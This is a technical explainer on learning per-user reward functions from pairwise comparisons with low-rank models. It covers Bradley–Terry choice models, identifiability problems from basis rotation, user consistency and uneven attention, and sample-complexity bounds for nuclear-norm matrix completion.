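# Learning many users' rewards from few comparisons: identifiability and sample complexity of low-rank models

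## The problem: many users, few comparisons each

Reward learning from comparisons turns people's choices into a score that a computer can optimise. A developer shows someone a prompt and two responses, and the person picks the better one. A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to every prompt-response pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for adapting a language model to human preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons are practical to collect because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

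Most such systems fit one reward for everybody, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. But people disagree about what makes a response good, and collecting more data does not make them agree. The obvious alternative is to fit one reward per user, but each user supplies very little data. For example, LM Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average, according to figures cited by Aiyer and Shao (2026) in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. Low-rank models are meant to overcome this shortage. They assume that users' rewards have a common structure and learn it from everyone's comparisons together, which leaves only a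 little to learn about each user.

### From rewards to choices

Write $r_u(x,y)$ for the reward that user $u$ attaches to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that $u$ prefers response $a$ to response $b$ as

$$P_u(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,a) - r_u(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

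The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to all of a user's rewards has no observable effect. The model also doesn't distinguish between large reward differences and consistent choices, which matters when rewards are added up across users. It excludes circular preferences, so no reward function in this model can describe a user who usually chooses $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$.

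### What one reward loses

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a small example about summaries. Three kinds of user, equally common, have these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| User 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Suppose a developer collects unlimited comparisons, covering every pair equally often, and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward to all of them. User 1 picks medium over long about 5 per cent of the time, while users 2 and 3 each do so 73 per cent of the time, so medium beats long in 50.3 per cent of all their comparisons. Medium beats short equally often by symmetry, and short and long tie. The fitted reward therefore ranks medium first, although medium has the lowest average reward of the three.

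The reason is that the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. User 1's preference for long over medium is three times as strong as the opposite preference of users 2 and 3, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as much (from 50 to 95 per cent, against 50 to 73), so users 2 and 3 together slightly outweigh user 1. The fitted reward is also almost flat, with medium ahead by about 0.013. A population that did not care about length would give nearly the same fit, so the fit does not show that two of the three users care a great deal. If each user received their own favourite, the average reward would be 3, while no single length can do better than 1.33.

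The fitted ranking can also depend on how often the developer samples each response. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, with two user types and three responses, raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent makes the first response rank highest instead of the second, even though no user's reward changes.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a larger case of this kind. They gave 60 artificial users conflicting tastes, so that users made opposite choices on 37 per cent of the distinct response pairs. One shared reward predicted 52 per cent of the choices held back for testing, while a separate reward for each user predicted 91 per cent. This shows how much accuracy a shared reward can lose, but the loss may not be typical, because they designed the disagreement and the same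 method found no reliable gain from individual rewards on two datasets from real people.

### Linear rewards and a shared basis

A reward function over all possible texts needs some restricted form before a finite dataset can pin it down. The usual choice is to run the prompt and response through a pretrained language model and take $d$ numbers from its internal state. These are the features, $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

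$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_u .$$

Estimating $\theta_u$ is then a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses, with one coefficient per feature. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3. Eldagla and colleagues drew 200 users from Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries, after removing everyone with fewer than 50 usable pairs. The median remaining user had only 225 pairs.

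The low-rank assumption shrinks the problem by requiring that

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u .$$

Here $B$, the shared basis, is a $d$-by-$r$ matrix with $r$ much smaller than $d$. Each column is a reward factor common to all users. The vector $w_u$ contains $r$ weights, which specify how much user $u$ cares about each factor and in which direction. One factor might reward brevity and another caution, but a factor need not match any quality that people have a name for. The model is called low-rank because the matrix with columns $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, one for each of the $N$ users, has rank at most $r$. The assumption is that people differ in how they weigh a handful of considerations, rather than in thousands of unrelated ways.

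In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) write $U\alpha_m$ for what is here $Bw_u$, where $m$ denotes a party. A party is a user or group, and each comparison in the dataset is labelled with the party that made it. Park and colleagues allow the shared part to be a non-linear function of the features, such as a small neural network, and keep only the user's part linear.

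### Counting the unknowns

Separate fits for $N$ users involve $Nd$ unknown numbers. A shared basis needs $dr$ numbers for $B$ and $Nr$ for the weights, but this counts some of them twice. Take any invertible $r$-by-$r$ matrix $R$, replace $B$ by $BR$ and replace every $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$. The product $Bw_u$ stays as it was, and so does every user's reward. Since $R$ has $r^2$ free entries, the true count is

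$$dr + Nr - r^2 .$$

With 4,096 features and 10 factors, the saving grows with the number of users:

| Users | Unknowns, separate fits | Unknowns, shared basis | Shared basis, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 409,600 | 41,860 | 419 |
| 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 50,860 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 40,960,000 | 140,860 | 14 |

With 1,000 users, there are about 51 unknowns per user instead of 4,096. Most of these are the user's share of the unknowns in the basis, which all users have in common, so each additional user adds only 10 unknowns.

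The count of 51 is a rough guide to how many comparisons sharing can save, not the number that suffices. Each comparison is one noisy bit, and estimating a real number with any accuracy takes many bits. The number needed also depends on how much the compared pairs vary and how much the users differ. If all 1,000 users had the same weights, their comparisons would contain information about one combination of factors and none about the other nine. Finding a number that suffices therefore requires error bounds.

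### User types as a special case

Sometimes it is more natural to assume that users fall into $k$ types and that all users of a type have the same reward. This is a low-rank model in which the columns of $B$ are the $k$ types' parameter vectors, and each user has a weight of 1 on their own type and 0 on all others. Once $B$ is known, we only need to learn a label between 1 and $k$ for each user, instead of the $r$ real numbers in the general model. If the dataset does not contain the labels, this becomes a mixture model, which has its own difficulties.

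Park and colleagues propose grouping users in this way when each user has given too few comparisons to learn a separate reward. They describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A group's reward fits none of its members exactly, but it is learned from all their comparisons.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an intermediate model. It requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so every user is a blend of $r$ extreme types. This restriction can reduce accuracy. With one factor, all users get the same reward, so the model cannot represent a user who dislikes what another likes. On the artificial population of Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of held-back choices with one factor and 89 per cent with two. Eldagla and colleagues' method, which permits negative weights, reached 89 per cent with one.

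### Where the theory comes from

Recommender systems faced the same shortage of data earlier. Collaborative filtering treats users' tastes as a large table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and fills in the missing entries by assuming that the table has low rank. Collaborative ranking does the same from comparisons. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) combines a low-rank table of scores with Bradley–Terry choices, and *Preference Completion* (2015) covers data consisting only of pairwise comparisons. Neither approach carries over directly to language models, because the table would need a column for every possible text. Bose and colleagues put the number of items at $V^K$, with a vocabulary $V$ of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a length $K$ of 2,048 tokens or more, so features replace the columns. Low-rank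 reward models also draw on multi-task learning, which fits many related prediction problems together; here each user is a task. Baxter analysed the general idea in 2000, and around 2020 Tripuraneni, Du and their co-authors proved that a shared linear representation can be learned from less data when the tasks are sufficiently varied. In March 2024 Zhong and colleagues circulated a first version of their analysis of RLHF with several parties, which learns a low-rank reward for each party and then selects one policy (a rule for choosing responses) for all of them. Park and colleagues followed in April with guarantees for personalised rewards and for clusters of users.

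### Four different targets

Results in this literature can look alike and still concern different quantities. It helps to keep four of them apart.

A developer needs the shared basis to serve people who were not in the original data. Bose and colleagues hold it fixed and fit only each newcomer's weights. Because of the matrix $R$ above, the individual columns of $B$ have no fixed meaning without further assumptions. The goal is therefore to recover the subspace they span, which is the set of all rewards that one can build from them.

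Predicting a user's choices on new prompts requires that user's reward, $Bw_u$. To estimate it, we need both the basis $B$ and the user's own comparisons.

The population's average reward uses the mean of all users' weights. Aiyer and Shao take average utility as the standard for ranking language models, and Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural objective when one policy must serve everyone. With a single comparison per user, no number of users is enough to determine the average reward in general, even though errors about individuals might be expected to cancel out. Some collective decisions also require more than the average. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population assigns three options the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1, so every option averages ½. The middle option best protects the worse-off half, but identifying it requires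 knowing the two groups' separate rewards.

Finding each user's best response can require much less than learning the user's full reward. User 1 in the summary example has rewards 0, 1 and 4, and an estimate of 0, 3 and 3.5 is badly wrong about medium summaries but still selects the long one. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) builds a theory on this observation, in which the learner has to be accurate only in those reward directions where an error could change which response ranks first. Kang assumes that every user's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. Without a margin, a tiny error in the estimated reward can change the choice, although the user then loses little.

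Someone who knew every user's reward could work out the average and the best responses, and also the basis if the users were varied enough. The reverse does not hold, since a learner may know the basis perfectly without knowing what a particular user wants.

### Identifiability and sample complexity

Learning any of these targets can fail in two ways, and the remedies are different.

A quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal it. *ResponseRank* (2025) mentions a simple case where this fails. Suppose users compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code. Adding 5 to the reward of every poem leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so more comparisons of the same sort cannot establish whether a user values a good poem above a good program. That would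 require a different sort of data or a further assumption.

Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to bring the error below a stated level with a stated probability. With 4,096 features, unlimited comparisons from one user alone would determine $\theta_u$ if the compared pairs vary in every feature direction, so $\theta_u$ is identifiable. But 50 comparisons constrain at most 50 directions and leave at least 4,046 unconstrained. Even within those 50 directions, a good fit is no evidence that the estimate is right, because if the feature differences are linearly independent, then for any pattern of answers, some $\theta_u$ reproduces all 50. More comparisons would solve this problem, and so would a known basis, which would leave only 10 unknowns to estimate from the same 50 comparisons.

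With many users, the amount of data depends on both the number of users, $N$, and the number of comparisons each user makes, $m$. Additional users improve the estimate of the basis, but once the basis is known, only more comparisons from a given user can improve the estimate of that user's weights. "Unlimited data" can therefore mean either ever more comparisons from each user or ever more users with $m$ held at two or three, and a quantity that is identifiable in one case may not be identifiable in the other.

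## What comparisons can determine about the shared factors

Suppose every user answered each comparison so many times that we knew their choice probabilities exactly. We could then invert the logistic function to turn each probability into a reward difference. Even so, more than one set of rewards, factors and weights would fit those differences perfectly. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but some would change what a developer concludes about the users.

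### A constant for each prompt

As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model determines a reward only up to an additive constant. Since users compare responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ across prompts and users.

In the linear model, the constant comes from features that describe only the prompt, such as its language. Both responses have the same value for such a feature, so it cancels out of the feature difference $\Delta = \phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$ and we cannot learn its coefficient. A developer can still choose the best response to a given prompt without this coefficient, but cannot determine which prompts the system already answers to a user's satisfaction, because reward levels on different prompts have no common zero.

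### Two stories about the same users

The shared basis is ambiguous in a way that affects how we describe people. Suppose one factor measures how detailed a response is and another how cautious it is. Ana's reward is detail plus caution, and Ben's is detail minus caution. We can write these rewards in terms of the original factors or in terms of two new ones:

| Factors | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Apparent story |
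|---|---|---|---|
| Detail; caution | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | Both want detail and disagree about caution |
| Detail plus caution; detail minus caution | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Two types of user with nothing in common |

If response $a$ scores 2 higher than response $b$ on detail and 1 higher on caution, Ana's reward difference is 3 and Ben's is 1 under both descriptions. Ana chooses $a$ 95 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent. Both descriptions give each user the same reward difference for every possible pair, so no comparison can distinguish them.

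This is the replacement of $B$ by $BR$ and $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$ from the count of unknowns, here with

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any other invertible $R$ would work as well. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this matters for anyone who tries to name the factors, because a suitable $R$ can give a column of the basis any desired cosine (a measure of how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1) with the direction of a concept such as "helpfulness", without changing any prediction.

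Similarity between users' weights is just as arbitrary. If we divide the caution factor by ten and multiply its weights by ten, Ana has weights (1, 10) and Ben has (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98. If we rescale the detail factor instead, their weights are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. A developer who groups users by their raw weights could therefore find Ana and Ben nearly opposite or nearly identical, depending on how the fit happened to scale the factors. Comparing their rewards on actual responses would be sounder, because those rewards do not depend on $R$.

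### Strong preferences or consistent choices

Users also differ in how carefully they choose. Let $\beta_u$ measure user $u$'s consistency, so that a high value means little noise:

$$P_u(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_u\,[\,r_u(x,a)-r_u(x,b)\,]\big).$$

A user who chooses $a$ 95 per cent of the time may have a reward difference of 3 and a consistency of 1, or a reward difference of 1 and a consistency of 3. The comparisons determine only the product of the two. We can still learn that Ana's preference on one pair is twice as strong as on another, because her consistency cancels out of the ratio, but we cannot learn whether her preference is stronger than Ben's.

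Consistency varies a great deal between people in at least one setting where the true differences are known. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 choices by 25 participants picking which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slopes of their choice curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. In a logistic model without bias, the least consistent participant would be right 61 per cent of the time when the bars differed by one step, and the most consistent 94 per cent. If these had been preferences between AI responses, an analyst who assumed equal noise would have concluded that one person cared six times as much as the other. The range may be different for preferences, where nobody can measure the true difference independently.

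The low-rank model predicts choices equally well with or without $\beta_u$, because $\beta_u B w_u = B(\beta_u w_u)$ and the user's weights can include it. But this ambiguity in the scale of a user's rewards can change an average over users. In the earlier summary example, user 1's rewards of 0, 1 and 4 could equally be 0, 0.25 and 1 with a consistency of 4. The predicted choices would be identical, but short summaries would then have the highest average reward instead of tying with long ones.

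### When the span and the individual rewards are recoverable

These ambiguities leave the span of $B$ and each user's reward to be determined, up to prompt constants and the user's own scale. With unlimited data, one user's comparisons determine $\theta_u$ if the compared pairs vary in every feature direction, because the exact choice probabilities then give $d$ independent linear equations for it. If $r$ such users have linearly independent weights, their vectors $\theta_u$ span the same subspace as the columns of $B$. Once this subspace is known, each further user has only $r$ unknown weights, so $r$ pairs are enough if their vectors $B^{\top}\Delta$ are linearly independent.

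Each step of this argument can fail. The first depends on which pairs users compare. Pukdee and colleagues show that, even when the model is correct, a Bradley–Terry fit is guaranteed to recover choice probabilities only on the compared pairs. If rewards are linear in the features, the guarantee also covers pairs whose feature difference is a linear combination of the compared pairs' feature differences, but no others. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) express the coverage requirement as a condition on the covariance matrix of the feature differences, whose smallest eigenvalue must stay above zero. This eigenvalue measures the variation in the direction where the pairs vary least.

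Ge and colleagues also show how much recovering $\theta_u$ depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose a user's weights are non-negative, and one response in every pair is higher on every feature. A user who never makes mistakes always picks that response, whatever the weights are, so the choices contain no information about them. With Bradley–Terry noise, the same pairs become informative. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another, a user who cares only about the first feature chooses $a$ 88 per cent of the time, and a user who cares only about the second does so 73 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the inferred weights therefore depends on how closely mistakes follow the logistic curve.

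The second step requires users with different weights, since users with identical weights reveal only one combination of factors. If everyone had Ana's tastes, that combination would be enough for existing users, but if Ben joined later, his reward would lie outside the recovered span. The last step requires a new user's comparisons to involve differences in every factor. If Ben only compares equally cautious responses, we learn his weight on detail but not his weight on caution.

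In practice, a single user may not compare enough pairs to cover all $d$ directions, so the users have to cover them jointly. Suppose each user answers $k$ different pairs, again with unlimited repetition. If $k$ is at most $r$, almost any $r$-dimensional subspace fits the data perfectly, because each user has $r$ free weights to match at most $r$ numbers. Each user's pairs beyond the $r$-th add one constraint each on the subspace, which has $r(d-r)$ free numbers, or 40,860 with 4,096 features and 10 factors. A thousand users must therefore answer at least 51 different pairs each, and 100,000 users at least 11. With 10 pairs each, no number of users is enough.

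This count treats the users' weights as arbitrary. If a developer draws users at random from a population and assigns them pairs at random, patterns across users provide additional information, so fewer pairs per user can suffice for some purposes.

### What makes a single factor identifiable

An individual column of $B$ has a definite meaning only if we rule out all other bases with the same span. One approach is to restrict the weights. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, but they put no comparable restriction on the basis.

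This excludes the first description of Ana and Ben, because Ben's weight on caution is negative (−1) and Ana's weights sum to 2. It allows the second, in which Ana and Ben are two pure types. It also allows a third, in which the factors are "detail plus twice caution" and "detail minus twice caution". Ana's weights are then (¾, ¼) and Ben's are (¼, ¾), and their rewards are the same as before. Both are now mixtures of two more extreme types that no user matches.

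If each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, the users' vectors $\theta_u$ are points within a shape whose corners are the columns of $B$. The shape is a line segment for two factors and a triangle for three. Any larger segment or triangle in the same plane that encloses all the points fits equally well.

This freedom disappears if every factor has a pure user, meaning one with a weight of 1 on that factor and 0 on all the others, and no factor is a blend of the rest. The corners are then exactly the users' points that are not mixtures of other users' points, so the factors are identifiable up to their order, which is only a matter of labelling.

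LoRe's training objective does not require pure users, so its constraints alone do not make its factors identifiable. Ana and Ben show that infinitely many bases can remain even with LoRe's constraint. Eldagla and colleagues write that removing the constraint loses identifiability, but removing it only adds bases to a set that can already be infinite. The existence of pure users is a substantive assumption about the population. It is hard to verify with few comparisons per user, because the points furthest out may belong to users with extreme tastes or to users with large estimation errors. LoRe also computes its weights with a softmax function, which returns only positive numbers, so a fitted user can come close to a corner but never reach it.

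Because the weights must sum to one, LoRe may need different factors to represent users who differ only in consistency. Someone with Ana's tastes but twice her consistency has the vector $2\theta_{\text{Ana}}$, which is not a mixture of Ana's and Ben's vectors. LoRe would need more extreme factors or an additional one to represent this user.

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$. They interpret the population's reward vector $B\bar w$ and the users' full vectors $B(\bar w + \delta_u)$, neither of which depends on $R$, rather than individual columns.

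However, the split itself does not come from the choices. We could add any vector to $\bar w$, subtract it from every $\delta_u$, and leave all predictions unchanged. What fixes the split is a penalty on the squared length of $B\bar w$, with strength $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$, and on the average squared length of $B\delta_u$, with strength $\lambda_\delta$. For given user vectors, the penalty is smallest at

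$$B\bar w = \frac{\lambda_\delta}{\lambda_{\text{pop}}+\lambda_\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^N \theta_u .$$

With the values they used to analyse the population term, 0.01 and 10, the term is 99.9 per cent of the average user's vector. It is therefore an average, although they describe it as the preferences common to the population. If two thirds of users had Ana's tastes and one third had Ben's, the term would favour caution, which Ben dislikes.

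When they do want separate axes, they take the directions in which users' rewards vary most and rotate them with varimax, a standard procedure that makes each axis involve as few elements as possible. The result is reproducible but rests on a convention, and no user's choices would be evidence that the rotated axes are the considerations people actually weigh.

Even an identifiable direction can be hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues represented each concept by asking a language model to write pairs of responses that differ in one quality, then averaging the feature differences. When they gave two language models the same instructions for six concepts, the two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.67. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the same reward could seem to favour repetition when judged by one model's examples and penalise it when judged by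 the other's. Noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because directions from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines of at least 0.85.

### One shared reward and unequal workers

Both the basis ambiguity and the consistency ambiguity appear in their simplest form when there is only one factor. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, study crowdworkers who all judge by the same reward but differ in reliability. Worker $s$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

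$$\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_i - r_j)\big), \qquad -1 \le \beta_s \le 1.$$

A worker with reliability 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with reliability 0 guesses, and one with reliability −1 systematically favours the worse item. A table with entries $\beta_s r_i$ has rank one.

In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons between pairs of photographs from a set of 9,150 faces, each time picking the older person. Separate rewards for each worker would involve about 37 million unknowns, while the rank-one model has 13,239, counted as in the general case. If we know the workers' reliabilities, the rewards are unique up to a constant as long as the comparisons link all the photographs, directly or through other photographs. Comparisons by workers who only guess do not count as links.

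With one factor, the matrix $R$ is a single number $c$. Multiplying all rewards by $c$ and dividing all reliabilities by $c$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Shejole and colleagues set the mean of the rewards to zero and their root mean square to one, which fixes the size of $c$ but not its sign.

The remaining ambiguity can reverse both the ranking of items and the judgement of which workers are honest. Suppose three photographs have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where a higher reward means an older face, and two workers have reliabilities of 1 and −0.5. The first worker picks photograph 1 over photograph 3 in 88 per cent of cases, and the second in 27 per cent. Reversing all the signs gives rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reliabilities of −1 and 0.5. The probabilities stay the same, but photograph 3 now ranks as the oldest face and the first worker is classed as adversarial instead of honest.

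Settling the direction requires outside information, such as a few photographs of people whose ages we know, or the assumption that most workers are reliable. Shejole and colleagues start their algorithm with every reliability at 0.8. They report that starting values of opposite sign perform identically and attribute this to the model's symmetry. But symmetry alone would produce two fits with opposite rankings, so equal accuracy requires another rule for choosing between them. Assuming a reliable majority would help little in their main synthetic test, which draws reliabilities evenly from −1 to 1, so adversaries are as common as honest workers.

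A worker who disagrees with everyone about a person's age can reasonably be called unreliable because age is a matter of fact, but the quality of an AI response often is not. A saboteur with a reliability of −1 makes the same choices as a sincere user with exactly opposite tastes, and a random clicker makes the same choices as an indifferent user. Eldagla and colleagues' one-factor model of real users gave 13 out of 1,000 fitted users a negative weight. The model cannot determine whether such users disagree with the majority, misread the task, or have negative weights because of estimation error.

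### When noise depends on the pair

So far, each user has had a single level of consistency. But the same person may notice some differences easily and miss others. A user who cares a great deal about accuracy might choose almost at random between a correct answer and a fluent one with a well-hidden error. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of a choice, the quantity inside $\sigma$, as

$$\ell_{ab} = \eta_{ab} + \beta_{ab}\,[\,r(a)-r(b)\,].$$

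Here $\beta_{ab}\ge 0$ measures how much attention the evaluator gives to the relevant difference, and $\eta_{ab}$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the response shown first.

Xing proves that comparisons cannot separate the three components, even if we know every choice probability exactly. For any reward function and any levels of attention, setting $\eta_{ab} = \ell_{ab} - \beta_{ab}[r(a)-r(b)]$ reproduces the data. If we rule out defaults, any reward function that ranks the two responses in each compared pair as the majority does still fits, with $\beta_{ab} = \ell_{ab}/[r(a)-r(b)]$. The data then determine the order within each pair but not the strength of the preference. If the choices split evenly, the data don't determine the order either, because the rewards may be equal or the evaluator may have missed a large difference.

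An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can get the ranking wrong in this situation. In Xing's example, responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators choose $a$ over $b$ 60 per cent of the time, $a$ over $c$ 60 per cent, and $b$ over $c$ 88 per cent, because the flaw in $c$ is easy to see next to $b$ but not next to $a$. The majority is right on every pair, but the fitted reward ranks $b$ first because $b$'s large margin over $c$ outweighs its narrow loss to $a$.

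A partial check for this problem is to sum the log-odds around each cycle of comparisons. If one reward function explains the choices, every sum must be zero. Here the log-odds are 0.4 for $a$ over $b$, 2 for $b$ over $c$ and −0.4 for $c$ over $a$, which sum to 2, so one reward function cannot explain them. But data that pass the check can still produce a misleading reward. If evaluators habitually favour concise answers, and each response gains a fixed bonus for concision, the cycles sum to zero and the fitted reward includes the bonus.

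Xing applied a version of the check to 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on LM Arena (then Chatbot Arena). About 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds was cyclic. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in twenty. The excess is evidence against a single reward, but only weak evidence for uneven attention, because pooling votes from many people and prompts can also create cycles. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

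For the low-rank model, uneven attention is a more serious problem than differences in overall consistency, because a user's weights generally cannot account for a multiplier that changes from pair to pair. Suppose two users care equally about accuracy, but only one checks facts. The other's choices hardly respond to errors, so the fitted model gives that user a low weight on accuracy, and a difference in attention looks like a difference in values. More comparisons of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

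Xing's proof allows a different level of attention for every pair, which is close to a worst case. If we could assume that attention depends only on, for example, the length of the responses, the data might determine more. We could also record something besides the choice, such as response time. In the experiment with the rotated bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information per trial about the size of the difference, whereas the choice carried 0.0001. Even 0.035 bits is very little, and people may take longer over AI responses for other reasons, such as the length of the text.

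## A fixed list of items: completing the user-by-item reward matrix

Real users usually answer each comparison only once, so we don't know their exact choice probabilities and need to work out how many single answers are enough. Statisticians first studied this question for recommender systems, where $N$ users choose between items, such as films, from a fixed list of $n$. There are no features, and the unknown is an $N$-by-$n$ matrix $\Theta$ whose entry $\Theta_{uj}$ is user $u$'s reward for item $j$.

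With a fixed list of items, the linear model has one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Each user's vector $\theta_u$ is then a row of $\Theta$, and the low-rank assumption is that $\Theta$ has rank at most $r$. The usual convention fixes each user's additive constant by requiring every row to sum to zero.

A reward matrix for 10,000 users and 1,000 items has 10 million entries, but with five factors it has rank five and only about 55,000 unknowns.

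### Replacing the rank with the nuclear norm

Finding the rank-five matrix that best fits the choices is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The standard remedy is to replace the rank with a quantity that is easier to optimise.

Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each made by multiplying one score per item by one weight per user. When the patterns are mutually orthogonal, their sizes are the singular values. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm, $\|\Theta\|_*$, is their sum. A matrix with a single singular value of 2 and one with four singular values of 1 have the same sum of squared entries, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 4. For a given sum of squared entries, the nuclear norm is smaller when a few patterns make up the whole matrix. Unlike the rank, it is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution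 that is only locally best.

The estimator in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\delta_i}\big)-y_i\,\delta_i\Big]+\lambda\,\|\Theta\|_* .$$

Here $T=Nm$ is the total number of comparisons, $\delta_i$ is the estimated reward difference between the two items in comparison $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the user chose the first item and 0 otherwise.

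The first term is the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. If the user chose the first item, the loss is 0.05 for an estimated difference of 3, 0.69 for a difference of 0 and 3.05 for a difference of −3. Fitting a choice even better once it fits well therefore reduces the loss only slightly, but a confident mistake adds a lot to it.

This term alone cannot share information between users, because each comparison involves only two entries in one user's row. The nuclear norm connects the rows. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) computes a closely related estimator by alternating two steps. The first moves the matrix towards a better fit, and the second subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets any negative result to zero. For example, subtracting 1 from singular values of 10, 6, 0.8 and 0.5 gives 9, 5, 0 and 0, so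 only two patterns survive. Patterns that fit one user's answers by chance tend to be small and disappear, while those that many users share remain. The subtraction also shrinks the genuine patterns.

### Why the rewards need a bound

Low rank alone is not enough to recover the rewards. Suppose 9,999 users are indifferent between all items, and one user has a reward of 1 for one film, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The matrix has rank one, but the only comparisons that are informative about those rewards are this user's comparisons involving at least one of the two films. If we choose users and pairs at random, such a comparison occurs about once in 2.5 million, so a dataset of 55,000 would probably contain none. The theory excludes such matrices by assuming that no reward exceeds some number $\alpha$ in absolute value, and it imposes the same limit on the estimate.

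Very large rewards are also hard to measure because the logistic curve flattens. A reward difference of 8 gives a choice probability of 99.97 per cent and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 per cent, so it would take thousands of answers to tell them apart.

With this limit, the root-mean-square error of the estimated rewards is at most a constant times

$$\max\!\Big(\alpha,\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{r\,\bar n\log \bar n}{T}},\qquad \bar n=\frac{N+n}{2},\quad \psi(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

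The factor in front is 9.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 405 for $\alpha=3$. This growth may be due more to the proof than to the problem. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2015) has a similar exponential factor in its bound, but in its simulations the error grew at most linearly with $\alpha$. In practice, neither that paper nor the 2014 analysis imposes the limit when computing the estimate.

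### How many comparisons per user

The estimator in *Preference Completion* minimises a loss subject only to $\|\Theta\|_*\le\sqrt{\tau Nn}$, with no limit on individual entries. A matrix of rank $r$ whose entries are at most $C$ in absolute value satisfies the constraint with $\tau=C^2r$, so $\tau$ combines the rank with the size of the rewards.

The guarantee concerns prediction. Its measure of error is the excess loss, which is the average loss over all users and all pairs of items, minus the lowest average that any matrix under the cap can achieve. In expectation,

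$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\; c_1\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(1+n/N)}{m}}\;\log(N+n),$$

where $c_1$ is a constant and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the data cover combinations of users and items. There is also a lower bound. For every algorithm, there is some reward matrix under the cap on which, with probability at least one half, the excess loss is at least

$$c_2\min\Big\{1,\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(1+n/N)}{m}}\Big\}.$$

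The two bounds differ only by constants, $\kappa$, and the logarithm. For rewards of moderate size, about $r(1+n/N)$ comparisons per user are therefore necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors.

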